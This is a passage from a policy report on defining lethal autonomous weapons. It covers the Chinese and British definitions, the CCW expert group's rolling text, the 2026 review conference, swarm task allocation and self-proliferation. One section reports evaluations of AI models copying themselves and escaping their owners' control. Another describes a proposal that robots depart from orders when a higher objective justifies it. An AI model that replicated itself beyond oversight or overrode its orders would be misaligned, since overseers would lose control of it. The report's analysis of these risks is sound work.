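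| Harpy, if its radio link fails | Yes | Yes, after launch | Yes | No, attacks radars | No |
| Harpy, with a working link | Yes | No, a person can abort | No | No | No |
| Phalanx, under supervision | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The mine comes closest, meeting four of the five criteria and failing only because it cannot learn. It is hard to see why anyone would build a weapon that met all five. Learning is useful in a weapon mainly for telling objects apart, which a device that kills regardless of the target does not need to do. Armies also have strong reasons to want a way to stop a weapon. A manufacturer that did build one could take it outside the definition by adding a radio command to switch it off.

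The requirement of indiscriminate effect also causes a legal problem. The laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot distinguish fighters from civilians, so a ban on weapons that meet all five conditions would apply only to weapons that no army may lawfully use.

CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) reports that on 13 April China's delegation said it wanted to negotiate a CCW protocol banning fully autonomous lethal weapons. The delegation stressed that the ban would cover only use, which would leave China free to develop them. On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements may still have been consistent under China's definition, because a swarm that can be recalled, or that attacks only military vehicles, falls outside the proposed ban however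 well it works without people.

### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

China's working paper *CCW GGE.1 2022 WP.6* (2022) changed the role of the five characteristics. It uses them to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and adds a class of "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control. Acceptable weapons must also comply with the laws of war, and people must be able to suspend them at any time.

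This improves on the 2018 paper because a weapon no longer has to be unacceptable to count as autonomous. Phalanx, for example, could now be classed as an acceptable autonomous weapon, where before it was not classed as autonomous. But the unacceptable class is as small as before, and may be smaller, because the paper says the characteristics of unacceptable weapons include but are "not limited to" the five. The most natural reading is that further conditions could apply.

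Many weapons also fit neither class. Harpy without a working radio link is not unacceptable, since it attacks only radars and does not evolve, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. The same is true of any munition that flies beyond radio range and picks its own target from a preset class, and most of the argument is about weapons of this kind. China wrote in the paper that the classification should not hamper further discussion of the definition, so it may not have meant the classification to be complete.

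### Britain and "higher-level intent"

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its definition of an autonomous system in a 2011 doctrine note and kept it in a revised doctrine in 2017. Such a system had to be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". It would use that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose among courses of action to bring about a desired state. It would not depend on human oversight, although people might still provide some.

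The idea resembles the way officers give orders to subordinates. A commander might tell a lieutenant to keep the enemy off a road until dark. The lieutenant can work out, without being told, that blocking a bridge would be enough, that refugees on the road are not the enemy, and that a ceasefire at noon cancels the order. The British scheme would class a machine as autonomous if it could fill in such gaps in its orders, and as automated if it only followed rules, however elaborate. The 2011 note states explicitly that a system without human levels of situational understanding should count only as automated.

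By this standard, Harpy, Phalanx and the munition over the road are all automated. They can select and destroy a target without human approval, but they do not understand why their crews want it destroyed.

The government also said repeatedly that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Critics objected that the threshold was so high that Britain gave up nothing by making this promise. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence found that the definition differed from those of most other governments. The committee thought this limited Britain's ability to take part in international debate, and asked the government to align the definition with those used elsewhere. The government replied that it had no plans to change it.

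There is also no agreed test for understanding. An inspector could give a machine vague orders and see whether it responds sensibly, but the definition does not specify how many it must get right, and some are much harder than others. Turning "watch this road and report any tanks" into a search pattern is much easier than recognising that a ceasefire has made an order obsolete. Language models can now turn loosely worded requests into steps, so the threshold may be closer than it was in 2011. But people still disagree about whether such programs understand anything, so a ministry that did not want its weapons classed as autonomous could continue to deny that they understand orders.

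Treating understanding as the trigger for concern is also odd. A machine that understood what its commander wanted would be safer in at least one respect than one that didn't, because it would be less likely to carry out an order in a way that led to an absurd result. The German index had a similar problem because it gave weapons more risk points for discriminating better between targets.

Britain has since moved away from this approach. Its defence AI policy of June 2022 opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That standard depends on what people do rather than on what the machine understands. In December 2023 another Lords committee was surprised to find that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, and recommended that it adopt one. The government declined, partly because it thought a narrow definition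 would soon be outdated.

That still seems to be the position. In September 2026, according to the UN's automated transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a British diplomat warmly welcomed the expert group's consensus report. The report contains a characterisation of these weapons, but the diplomat did not adopt it as Britain's own in that statement.

### The case for a demanding definition

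The most practical argument for a high threshold is that a ban has to leave armed forces the weapons they already depend on. If a treaty banned every weapon that selects and engages targets on its own, navies would have to give up guns like Phalanx or switch them to a mode too slow to stop a missile, and no major naval power would sign it. A narrower definition would leave those guns out, which makes a total ban on the weapons it does cover at least conceivable.

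States have also banned a weapon when hardly any were in service. They did so in 1995 with a CCW protocol prohibiting lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. So the Chinese and British definitions describe no existing weapon, but this isn't a decisive objection to either. One could reasonably want to rule out machines that choose their own purposes before anyone has invested in them.

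Another argument is that such machines would create a problem that existing weapons do not. A commander who sends a munition against one model of launcher has decided what kind of thing it should destroy, even though the munition may make mistakes. If the weapon changes its targets or purpose, that decision no longer determines what it will attack. British doctrine writers also understandably wanted to reserve the word "autonomous" for machines that govern themselves in some serious sense, and not apply it to a sophisticated missile.

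These points support a rule about machines that change their goals, but they do not show that the same test should decide which weapons the rules cover. A munition may strike a bus because it resembles a launcher, whether or not the munition can understand orders or learn, and neither definition covers that danger. The practical argument about Phalanx also depends on the assumption that any weapon above the threshold must be illegal. If crossing the threshold only brought duties, such as testing the weapon or limiting where it may operate, navies would find a lower threshold much easier to accept.

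The CCW discussions have moved toward what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. This requires a definition broad enough to cover both groups. The obvious candidate was selecting and engaging a target, the test that the Pentagon and the Red Cross already used.

### The rolling text

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from 2024 to 2026 on a draft that delegates called the rolling text. The Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising it. The group's mandate was to formulate elements of a possible instrument by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

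Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) quotes an early version of the rolling text, which is close to the American definition. That version covers weapons that can select and engage a target on their own once someone has activated them, and it does not mention understanding or learning. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A drone that finds targets and a munition that strikes them could therefore count as one system, which addresses part of a problem that Roff raised.

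Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from a disarmament group that follows the talks, calls "identify" one of the most debated issues of the September 2025 session, when the chair's text had only "select and engage". The word was back by December. Because "and" joins the three functions, a weapon must perform all of them to be covered, so each added function can shrink the class. Suppose an analyst marks thirty vehicles in a video as enemy launchers, and a munition then decides which one to hit. A government could argue that the munition identified nothing and therefore falls outside the text. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) warned in January that the word could narrow the scope. The addition is unnecessary if "select" already includes identifying, as the Red Cross reads it.

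The dispute over "lethal" has had less effect. Human Rights Watch and many delegations wanted to delete the word, but it stayed. However, the December text says that using a weapon without causing deaths, for instance to destroy equipment, does not exclude it from the characterisation. Lethality therefore limits the class less than it did in China's list.

The paragraph containing the characterisation, by then numbered 25, was unsettled almost to the end. The UN disarmament office's document list (UNODA, 2026) includes suggestions from the chair on that paragraph alone, dated 31 August, the first day of the final week. Three days later, the chair asked delegates not to discuss it because he was still thinking about it, according to an automated transcript (UN, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

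### Capability, purpose and groups of targets

On the last day, 4 September, the chair read out how the group understood paragraph 25. According to the automated UN transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole characterisation. It does not depend on the purpose a system was designed for or on its primary function, and the group had considered but not adopted proposals to make it do so. A company therefore could not keep an armed drone out of the class by marketing it as mainly a surveillance aircraft. The 1995 laser protocol, by contrast, applies only to weapons specifically designed to blind.

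He also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they specify only a category, and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the system still falls within the characterisation.

The chair's explanation counts against Roff's suggestion that a weapon which matches objects to a library only detects what people have already selected, because it implies that a crew can choose a model of launcher without choosing the target. The munition over the road is therefore a lethal autonomous weapon, on this account, when the crew sends it to find any launcher of that model. The United States had made a similar distinction in its statement *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), which set apart cases where an operator has not expressly intended to strike a specific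 target or group of targets.

The characterisation is less clear when the crew sends the same munition against four launchers that a drone has just filmed. The contrast between a specific group and a category implies that this attack falls outside the characterisation. Yet the munition can still choose from the whole category, and capability is supposed to determine whether the characterisation applies. The chair said only that delegates should read the two sentences together. The American directive has the same difficulty with ability and intended use.

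The threshold is still much lower than China's and Britain's. Both countries welcomed the report that contains it, but they did not give up their own views by doing so, since the characterisation is expressly without prejudice to any future understanding.

### Changing goals as something to prevent

The ability to change goals moved from the definition to the list of safeguards. Under the December version, a weapon is autonomous if it can identify, select and engage a target, and states should ensure that it cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This seems a better place for the idea, because it addresses the special danger of self-changing machines without leaving all other weapons unregulated.

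The text does not define mission parameters, however. Under an earlier item in the same list, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. If those are the parameters, a munition that added generator lorries to its target profile would breach the safeguard, but it could fly around a jammer inside its search area without doing so. Changes of plan are harder to classify, because a munition that circles for an extra ten minutes to wait for a better shot has altered the duration, and somebody would have to decide whether that change was significant.

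In the September revision, the chair replaced terms such as "substantially" with "material" because he found them unhelpfully ambiguous, though "material" is not obviously more exact. On the last day, Türkiye put on record that it understood the safeguard to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. Navigation is easy to accept, but self-protection could mean either dodging a missile or firing at whatever launched it, which might not be a target the crew had in mind.

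Other requirements for the machine's behaviour did disappear from the December text. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that some participants missed the earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. That language returned in the draft of July 2026. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised that draft for requiring a weapon's functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Roughly, people should be able to foresee what the weapon will do, count on it to do that, and afterwards reconstruct what happened and why.

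On 3 September the chair tried to keep the paragraph by clarifying the terms, which some delegations did not regard as agreed concepts in the laws of war. The final report omits them, along with the references to ethics and to design and development. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the weaker text to a few states, including Russia and the United States, that demanded changes to widely supported provisions. Of all the deletions, that of predictability matters most for goal-changing weapons, because it was the closest concept in the draft to China's criterion of evolution beyond human expectations.

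The Red Cross had wanted even the July draft to go further. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Such objects stay military, whereas a bus carrying soldiers may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon reaches it. Both proposals would restrict weapons according to their targets, regardless of how intelligent the machine is.

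### The November decision

The expert group recommended that the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, endorse its elements and decide on future work. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 CCW members with a vote. Those 70 were a majority of the convention's 128 parties, but the convention decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough.

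Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters reporting, says the proposal failed to win consensus. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control.

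The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. A binding protocol is one option, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

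The mandate now requires the group to produce an instrument and not just possible elements of one, but it does not protect the low threshold. The December version of the characterisation allowed for later changes and for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and Türkiye's statement in September indicates that the final paragraph is still without prejudice to future understandings. Governments could use that opening to exempt a limited set of weapons, such as guns that defend crewed ships against missiles. They could also exclude any weapon that follows rules its operators have set, which would in effect restore the old British threshold.

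## Swarming and self-proliferation

Under the CCW draft of December 2025, several machines that work together, such as a swarm, can count as one weapon. The machines in a swarm divide up work that a crew would otherwise assign. Self-proliferating machines would also increase their own number, or the number of machines running a given program. Armies already use small swarms in combat, but nobody has publicly shown a weapon that copies itself.

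### Ten drones and four targets

A swarm doesn't need a leader. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times, compares swarms to flocks of starlings, in which the group's movement emerges from simple rules that every bird follows.

Suppose ten munitions search a 10 km stretch of road. They start 1 km apart, with drone 1 at 0.5 km and drone 10 at 9.5 km. Each is programmed to stay halfway between its neighbours. If the enemy shoots down drone 5, drone 4 has neighbours at 2.5 and 5.5 km, so it moves from 3.5 to 4 km. Drone 6 moves from 5.5 to 5 km for the same reason. The others then shift by smaller amounts until the gaps are even again.

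Suppose all ten drones are still flying and they find four vehicles: launcher A at 2 km, a radar at 5 km, launcher B at 8 km and a supply lorry at 9 km. The crew has valued the radar at 9 points, each launcher at 8 and the lorry at 5, and wants two drones on each vehicle. The drones can use an auction to decide which goes where. Each drone calculates a bid for every vehicle, in this example the vehicle's value minus its distance in kilometres.

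| Drone | Radar | Launcher A | Launcher B | Lorry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 | Reserve |
| 2 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 | Launcher A |
| 3 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | Launcher A |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | Reserve |
| 5 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | Radar |
| 6 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | Radar |
| 7 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | Lorry |
| 8 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 | Launcher B |
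| 9 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | Launcher B |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | Lorry |

Each drone starts with the vehicle for which its bid is highest. Drones 1 to 3 bid for launcher A, drones 4 to 7 for the radar, and drones 8 to 10 for launcher B. The two highest bidders win each vehicle, which leaves drones 1, 4, 7 and 10 unassigned. None of them can outbid a winner elsewhere, so only the lorry remains. Drones 7 and 10 take it, while drones 1 and 4, whose bids for it are negative, stay in reserve.

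Each drone records the two highest bids it knows of for each vehicle, exchanges this record with the drones in radio range, and gives up its vehicle if two others have bid higher, so no machine has to act as auctioneer. *Dynamic Decentralized 3D Urban Coverage and Patrol with UAVs* (2024) uses a similar method for drones that patrol buildings and caps the number of drones at each building. *Distance-based Multiple Non-cooperative Ground Target Encirclement for Complex Environments* (2024) assigns two drones to each target, and a drone's bid rises as it gets closer.

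According to *Greedy Decentralized Auction-based Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems* (2021), auctions reliably produce a conflict-free assignment, but not necessarily the best one. Here the winning bids add up to 54. Sending drone 7 to launcher B and drone 9 to the lorry would raise the total to 55 and save a kilometre of flying, but drone 9 bids more for the launcher than for the lorry.

Lost messages can do more damage. If jamming cuts all contact between drones 1–5 and drones 6–10, each half holds its own auction. The radar then gets four drones, two from each half, and the lorry gets only one. *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range* (2018) warns that an auction can produce an arbitrarily bad assignment when the tasks change during a mission.

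The attack can follow another short rule, in which one drone of each pair dives first and the other follows only if its camera shows a miss. If the enemy shoots down drone 6 on its way to the radar, drone 4 can leave the reserve and take its place.

### What one operator can still decide

The crew in this example chose the road, the kinds of vehicle, their values and the number of drones for each. They could also require approval before any drone dives. They left the software to assign drones to vehicles, which is a separate decision from choosing which vehicles the swarm attacks.

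Under the American directive, the swarm is classified the same way as a single munition. It is semi-autonomous if an operator marks the four vehicles on a screen and the auction only assigns drones to them, and autonomous if the crew specifies only the road and the kinds of vehicle.

Companies that sell swarm software generally say that a person marks the targets. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe software that works out which drone is best placed based on its location, payload and chances of survival, while the operator confirms the target and decides whether to attack. Alex Fink runs Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine that makes such software, so this is a vendor's account. In blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026), he said that after the drones deploy themselves in an area, either pilots attack manually or operators pick the targets and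 the drones attack them. He said the technology could not yet be trusted to judge whether a target is relevant.

Large numbers make this arrangement harder to maintain. OFFSET, a DARPA programme, planned for teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, reports that one person supervised 100 robots in its field studies, but that the measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold.

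A swarm described as having "one operator" can also depend on a larger crew. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how one OFFSET team divided its people into five roles after a series of large field experiments. A commander directed the mission, an operator turned the plan into swarm tactics, and a "swarm health engineer" monitored the network and individual machines. The other two roles were field operations officer and support staff. The team found that each role was about as much as one person could handle.

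Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to examine a target properly. A swarm of 250 munitions, with two assigned to each target, could attack 125 targets. Checking them all would take one operator almost 42 minutes, longer than many small drones can fly. The army could add operators, use fewer drones, or let the operator approve targets in batches. Batch approval formally keeps a human in the loop, but the operator may have looked at only a few of the targets.

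### Launched together or coordinating

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war in Ukraine, because people routinely apply it to large Russian attacks with Shaheds, long-range drones that explode on impact. Fifty drones flying separately to preset coordinates can overwhelm an air defence, but they are a salvo rather than a swarm, because if one is shot down, no other drone takes over its target.

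Outside observers often cannot tell which of the two has taken place. On 13 March 2026, Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes by 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. The Straits Times reported only that swarms "may have played a role".

Some weapons avoid hitting the same target by following a fixed order. Britain's Brimstone missiles can attack in sequence when fired in a salvo, with the first taking the highest-priority target and the second the next. Russia's V2U drones use a simple form of coordination that relies on painted wings instead of radio, with each drone's wing colour determining its place in the order. If the second drone's camera shows that the first has missed, the second takes over the first drone's target. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up in the order, and the drones following it move up too.

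Ukraine's cargo drones are coordinated from a central point. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map, the system calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding, and the operator takes manual control of each drone in the last few minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry does not describe the drones as dividing work among themselves, so by the definition used here they are a group under shared control.

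Evidence of drones that coordinate in combat is real but mostly concerns small groups:

- Israel used what The Straits Times calls the first combat drone swarm in Gaza in 2021, to find groups firing rockets. How the drones communicated is unclear.
- Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets drones fly to an area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until they receive an order to strike targets that the operator has identified.
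- Swarmer reportedly had its first success in September 2025 with one scout and two bombers. The operator used the scout to find a target and the bombers attacked it automatically. The company says it has tested swarms of up to 25.
- Nemyx, from the American company Auterion, lets drones attack targets in priority order and replaces any drone that is lost. A Pentagon video released in January 2026 shows it directing several drones, and the company's software may already be doing this in Ukraine.

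Fink and Westlake say that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They don't say how many of those missions used drones that coordinated with each other, and the reported date of the first swarm success suggests that many did not. In May 2026, the director of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre said swarms were still in the test phase. The deputy commander of the armed forces said projects existed but were not yet large-scale.

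The head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of drone software, told the same conference that swarms were "completely overrated". His company has a competing product in mind, large numbers of drones that can each find targets alone. His position is also reasonable on engineering grounds, because such drones don't need the mesh networks through which a swarm shares data. Some Ukrainian analysts think the difficulty of enlarging these networks will delay mature swarms of tens of drones by two or three years.

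Trials elsewhere have also involved small numbers of drones. Mediafax's *Noul război* reports that the British army and its partners tested eight drones that an operator could command as a group in an eight-week experiment. In an exercise on Salisbury Plain, British, American and Australian troops launched up to six drones at a time to scan assigned areas. The American company Lockheed Martin demonstrated a defensive swarm that adjusts its formation as attacking drones change course. The company says the formation held when some drones temporarily lost their connection.

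In November 2026, American combat drones designed to fly with crewed fighters flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, 2026). That month the Pentagon also announced that it was developing software to let one operator control a mixed fleet in several domains, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms*, 2026). The announcement included no test results.

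The largest claims about swarming have the weakest support. Life.ru's *Перегрузка ПВО на 400%* repeats an unverified Russian claim that groups of 20 to 30 drones divided up scouting, decoy and strike roles in February 2026. A social media post in TV Azteca's *Así operan los poderosos enjambres de drones autónomos, resistentes a interferencias electrónicas* (2026) says one vehicle in China's Atlas system can control nearly 100 drones. Neither source shows whether or how the drones coordinated.

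### Copying, enlisting and building

People could use "self-proliferation" for at least three abilities, and they have little in common technically.

Software can copy itself to another machine. If a munition's targeting program installed itself on a surveillance drone without anyone ordering it, there would be two working copies of the program but the same number of aircraft. Software doesn't have to be intelligent to do this. Computer worms, for example, are not intelligent, but they have spread through networks since the 1980s. When a crew loads the same program onto fifty drones, this is ordinary maintenance because a person ordered the copies.

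A robot can also enlist robots that already exist. The ten drones over the road might accept two more from a neighbouring unit whose operator has lost contact, and include them in the next auction. The swarm would then have grown to twelve without copying anything. If it had to install its own program on the newcomers before they could join, the installation would be copying, but enlisting them would still be a separate act.

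Finally, a robot can build other robots. This counts as copying itself only if the new machine works and is the same kind as its builder. A printer that makes spare propellers doesn't qualify, and neither does a factory that builds drones because a manager ordered them.

### What the published lists include

A short two-part primer on autonomous weapons, posted on a blog in July 2010, covers neither swarming nor self-proliferation and doesn't mention groups of machines. The first part, *Autonomous Weapons* (2010), covers sensing, deciding what counts as a target, choosing how to respond, and learning new rules. *Drone Basics* (2010), posted the next day, defines an autonomous weapon as a machine that can decide by itself whether to use lethal force, and adds the abilities to tell friend from foe and to learn "on the fly".

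Hill and Thompson (2016), in *Five Giant Leaps for Robotkind*, come closer. They taught at the US Army War College and proposed five tests for future weapons, arguing that the United States should develop lethal autonomous ones. Robots would have to:

1. rescue hostages faster than the best human teams and with fewer mistakes, deciding for themselves whether to kill
2. form working teams after someone has scattered them without communications, as American paratroopers did in Normandy in 1944
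3. modify or create equipment from materials at hand
4. invent new ways of fighting
5. depart from orders when a higher objective justifies it

The paratrooper test is about swarming, and it includes a form of enlisting, since scattered machines have to join whatever group they can find. It is harder than the auction over the road, where the drones started in contact with one another. Hill and Thompson complained that Pentagon policy forbade even developing systems that select and engage targets when communications fail. The 2012 directive's rule was narrower. It barred uncrewed semi-autonomous weapons from choosing their own targets if they lost contact, and left autonomous weapons to the senior review.

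A robot could pass Hill and Thompson's equipment test by building a second robot or by turning wreckage into armour, but they never require a robot to copy itself. They discuss whether robots should want to preserve themselves, and imagine one AI "mind" spread over many aircraft and ships. That would be one program operating many machines, without building new ones.

The table adds the lists from earlier sections.

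| List | Collective action | Making copies |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force chart (2002) | Yes, from level 5 up | No |
| ALFUS (2007) | Yes, as part of mission complexity | No |
| Blog primer (2010) | No | No |
| MARA (2015) | No separate entry, though it scored two swarms | No |
| Hill and Thompson (2016) | Yes, the paratrooper test | No, though the equipment test is close |
| Roff's indices (2016) | Partly, as automatic sharing of information | No |
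| Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) | Yes, under interoperability | No |
| China's five characteristics (2018) | No | No |
| Stop Killer Robots (2022) | Yes, as the number of systems operating together | No |

Scharre's three dimensions of autonomy, which he also set out in War on the Rocks, include neither swarming nor self-proliferation. China's criterion of "evolution" concerns a weapon that expands its abilities, which it could do without copying itself. So collective action is common in capability lists for military robots, while self-proliferation is at best very rare. It is more common in the tests that governments and companies run on general AI models, where the worry is that a program might escape its owner's control.

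The older lists understandably omit self-proliferation. They describe what engineers were building or what armies had bought, and no army was asking for weapons that multiply.

### How far copying has got

The best-known evidence on self-replicating software comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. It breaks self-replication into four skills: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's own files, installing them on another computer, and keeping the copy running. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that success on simplified versions of such tasks, in controlled settings, had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. To replicate over the internet, a model would have to complete several of these tasks in sequence without anyone noticing, and the institute judged that models could not yet do this.

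A rough calculation shows why both parts of that caveat matter. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. With ten attempts, it would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, so it matters a lot whether anyone notices the failures. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps are not independent and 60% is an overall result, not a rate for each step. Developers have released stronger models since 2025, so the old scores probably understate what current models can do.

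These results provide little evidence about drones, because the models the institute tests are large programs that normally run in data centres, and most could not fit on a munition. A drone's recognition program is much smaller and therefore easier to copy, but it cannot rent a server or get past a password. The more plausible danger is a general AI model that manages a fleet of drones and installs software on them, since it might have both the skill and the access.

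Physical copying is much further behind. In 2005, Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built a robot from four motorised cubes. It assembled a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes, using identical cubes that people supplied at fixed points. The RepRap project, which began in Britain the same year, designed a 3D printer that prints many of its own plastic parts, but people have to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the machine.

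In both cases the machine didn't make the parts that were hard to make. A munition also needs batteries, a camera, a processor and an explosive, which come from different industries. A robot that assembles munitions from finished parts is conceivable with present technology, and might be useful to an army near the front. Whether it counted as self-proliferating would depend on who decided how many munitions to make, and it could make only as many as its supply of parts allowed.

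### Selection, scale and recall

Neither swarming nor self-proliferation by itself puts a weapon over the American threshold, which depends on whether the weapon selects and engages targets on its own. A group of 400 munitions that fly to coordinates chosen by a planner does not cross it, although a single munition that picks its own target would. A mapping program that copies itself does not cross it either, because it doesn't select or engage targets.

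But swarming can make an attack differ from the one a person approved. An operator who approves an attack on the radar by drones 5 and 6 may not expect drone 4 to arrive as a replacement twenty minutes later, when a repair crew has gathered around the wreck. If the radio link breaks, four warheads may hit a target for which the operator approved two, and the extra blast could harm people nearby. Both results follow from the allocation rules, even though a person selected the target.

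The behaviour of swarms can be hard to predict. In *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a study from the American research organisation CNA, Ilachinski (2017) lists the military advantages of swarms, including the ability to continue after losing a member. He also considers unexpected group behaviour virtually certain in sufficiently complex systems. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required developers to analyse such behaviour, but he found that existing test methods made no provision for it. Even thorough testing of one drone may miss a fault that appears only when ten drones exchange messages.

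Self-proliferation raises a different problem for the American definition, which describes what a weapon can do "once activated". Someone has to activate a munition and can answer for that decision, but nobody activates a copy that installs itself. An army could say that activating the original also covered its copies, but whoever activated it might not have known how many copies there would be, or where. A copy would still count as autonomous under the definition if it could select and engage targets, but the definition doesn't specify who would be responsible for it.

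A more practical danger is that larger swarms are harder to recall completely. If each drone has a 98% chance of receiving an order to return, all ten drones in the example will receive it about 82% of the time. With 250 drones, that chance falls below 1%, and on average five keep flying. The chances of recalling every drone are calculated as if failures were independent. Jamming usually affects drones in the same area together, so a commander might more often recall the entire swarm or lose contact with a large part of it.

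The commander of a 250-drone swarm knows how many drones to recall. If a system makes copies of itself that nobody ordered, there may be no reliable count, and a recall could appear complete while some copies were still active. Limits on individual weapons would also fail, because a cap of one strike per munition holds ten munitions to ten strikes but permits twenty if each enlists another. The cap would have to apply to the whole group. An expiry time is more robust because it works without a radio link, provided that every copy inherits it.

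## Checklists for developers and commanders

An expiry time protects people only if a developer builds it in and a commander checks it before the mission. CNA, the research organisation that had published Ilachinski's study of swarms, produced a checklist of such points for the US Navy. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) lists 565 questions, in 13 categories, to consider before transferring a decision to a machine. One question is whether the machine has a switch that disables its autonomous functions after a set time. The list has no scale and produces no score.

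### Thirteen dimensions

The researchers extracted 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents. These included papers by groups that want to ban autonomous weapons, military targeting manuals, and studies of self-driving cars, facial recognition and software that recommends loans or parole. The researchers removed duplicates and any concern that autonomy did not cause, that raised no legal or ethical issue, or that nobody could measure or test. They then grouped the remaining 565 by similarity and called the groups "dimensions of autonomous decision-making".

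| Dimension | One of its questions, reworded |
|---|---|
| Standard semantics and concepts | Does everyone involved mean the same thing by "autonomy"? |
| Continuity of legal accountability | Is the accountable person the only one who can transfer a decision to the machine? |
| Degree of autonomy | Can an operator adjust the autonomy of each function separately? |
| Necessity of autonomy | Could a non-autonomous system do the job? |
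| Command and control | If the link fails, can the machine abandon the mission and return to base? |
| Protected persons and objects | Can it tell retreating troops from surrendering ones? |
| Pre-operational audit logs | Is there a record of everyone who had access to the training data? |
| Operational audit logs | Does the machine record the loss of a data link? |
| Human-machine teaming | Will operators lose the skills they need to take over? |
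| Test and evaluation adequacy | Did testers push the system to its breaking point? |
| Training and education | Can commanders recognise an attack that corrupts the training data? |
| Mission duration and geographic extent | Do the autonomous functions switch off outside the authorised area? |
| Civil and natural rights | Did developers look for bias in the training data? |

The questions vary greatly in difficulty. "Does the IAS [intelligent autonomous system] record all commands it receives?" is a simple factual question. "Can the IAS distinguish between benign and hostile intentions?" concerns a distinction that soldiers often can't make about people standing in front of them, and Stumborg and colleagues expect that this ability would need extensive basic research.

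The questions are not ranked, because their importance depends on the mission. Counting how often a concern came up would also have been misleading. Recognising a surrender is clearly important in many situations, but only two of the documents mentioned it.

The list covers unarmed machines as well as weapons, and software that advises people as well as software that acts. It also covers swarms, and includes a question about whether an operator can still command a machine that is part of a swarm. It has no question about whether a machine can copy itself.

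### From a question to a contract and a mission check

A small change in grammar turns a question into a contractual requirement. For example, Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a system can recognise symbols, such as a red cross or red crescent, that mark protected people and objects. "Can the system recognise" becomes "the system shall recognise", and a company that doesn't deliver this ability generally doesn't get paid.

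A programme manager would drop the questions that don't apply and divide the rest into essential and desirable requirements. (The Pentagon calls the essential ones "threshold" requirements, a term unrelated to the autonomy threshold.) The researchers also wanted the Pentagon to treat features that enable ethical use as critical, by making them a mandatory "key performance parameter" for every autonomous system. They argued that policies without enforcement seldom work, citing the department's long and unsuccessful attempts to require data sharing.

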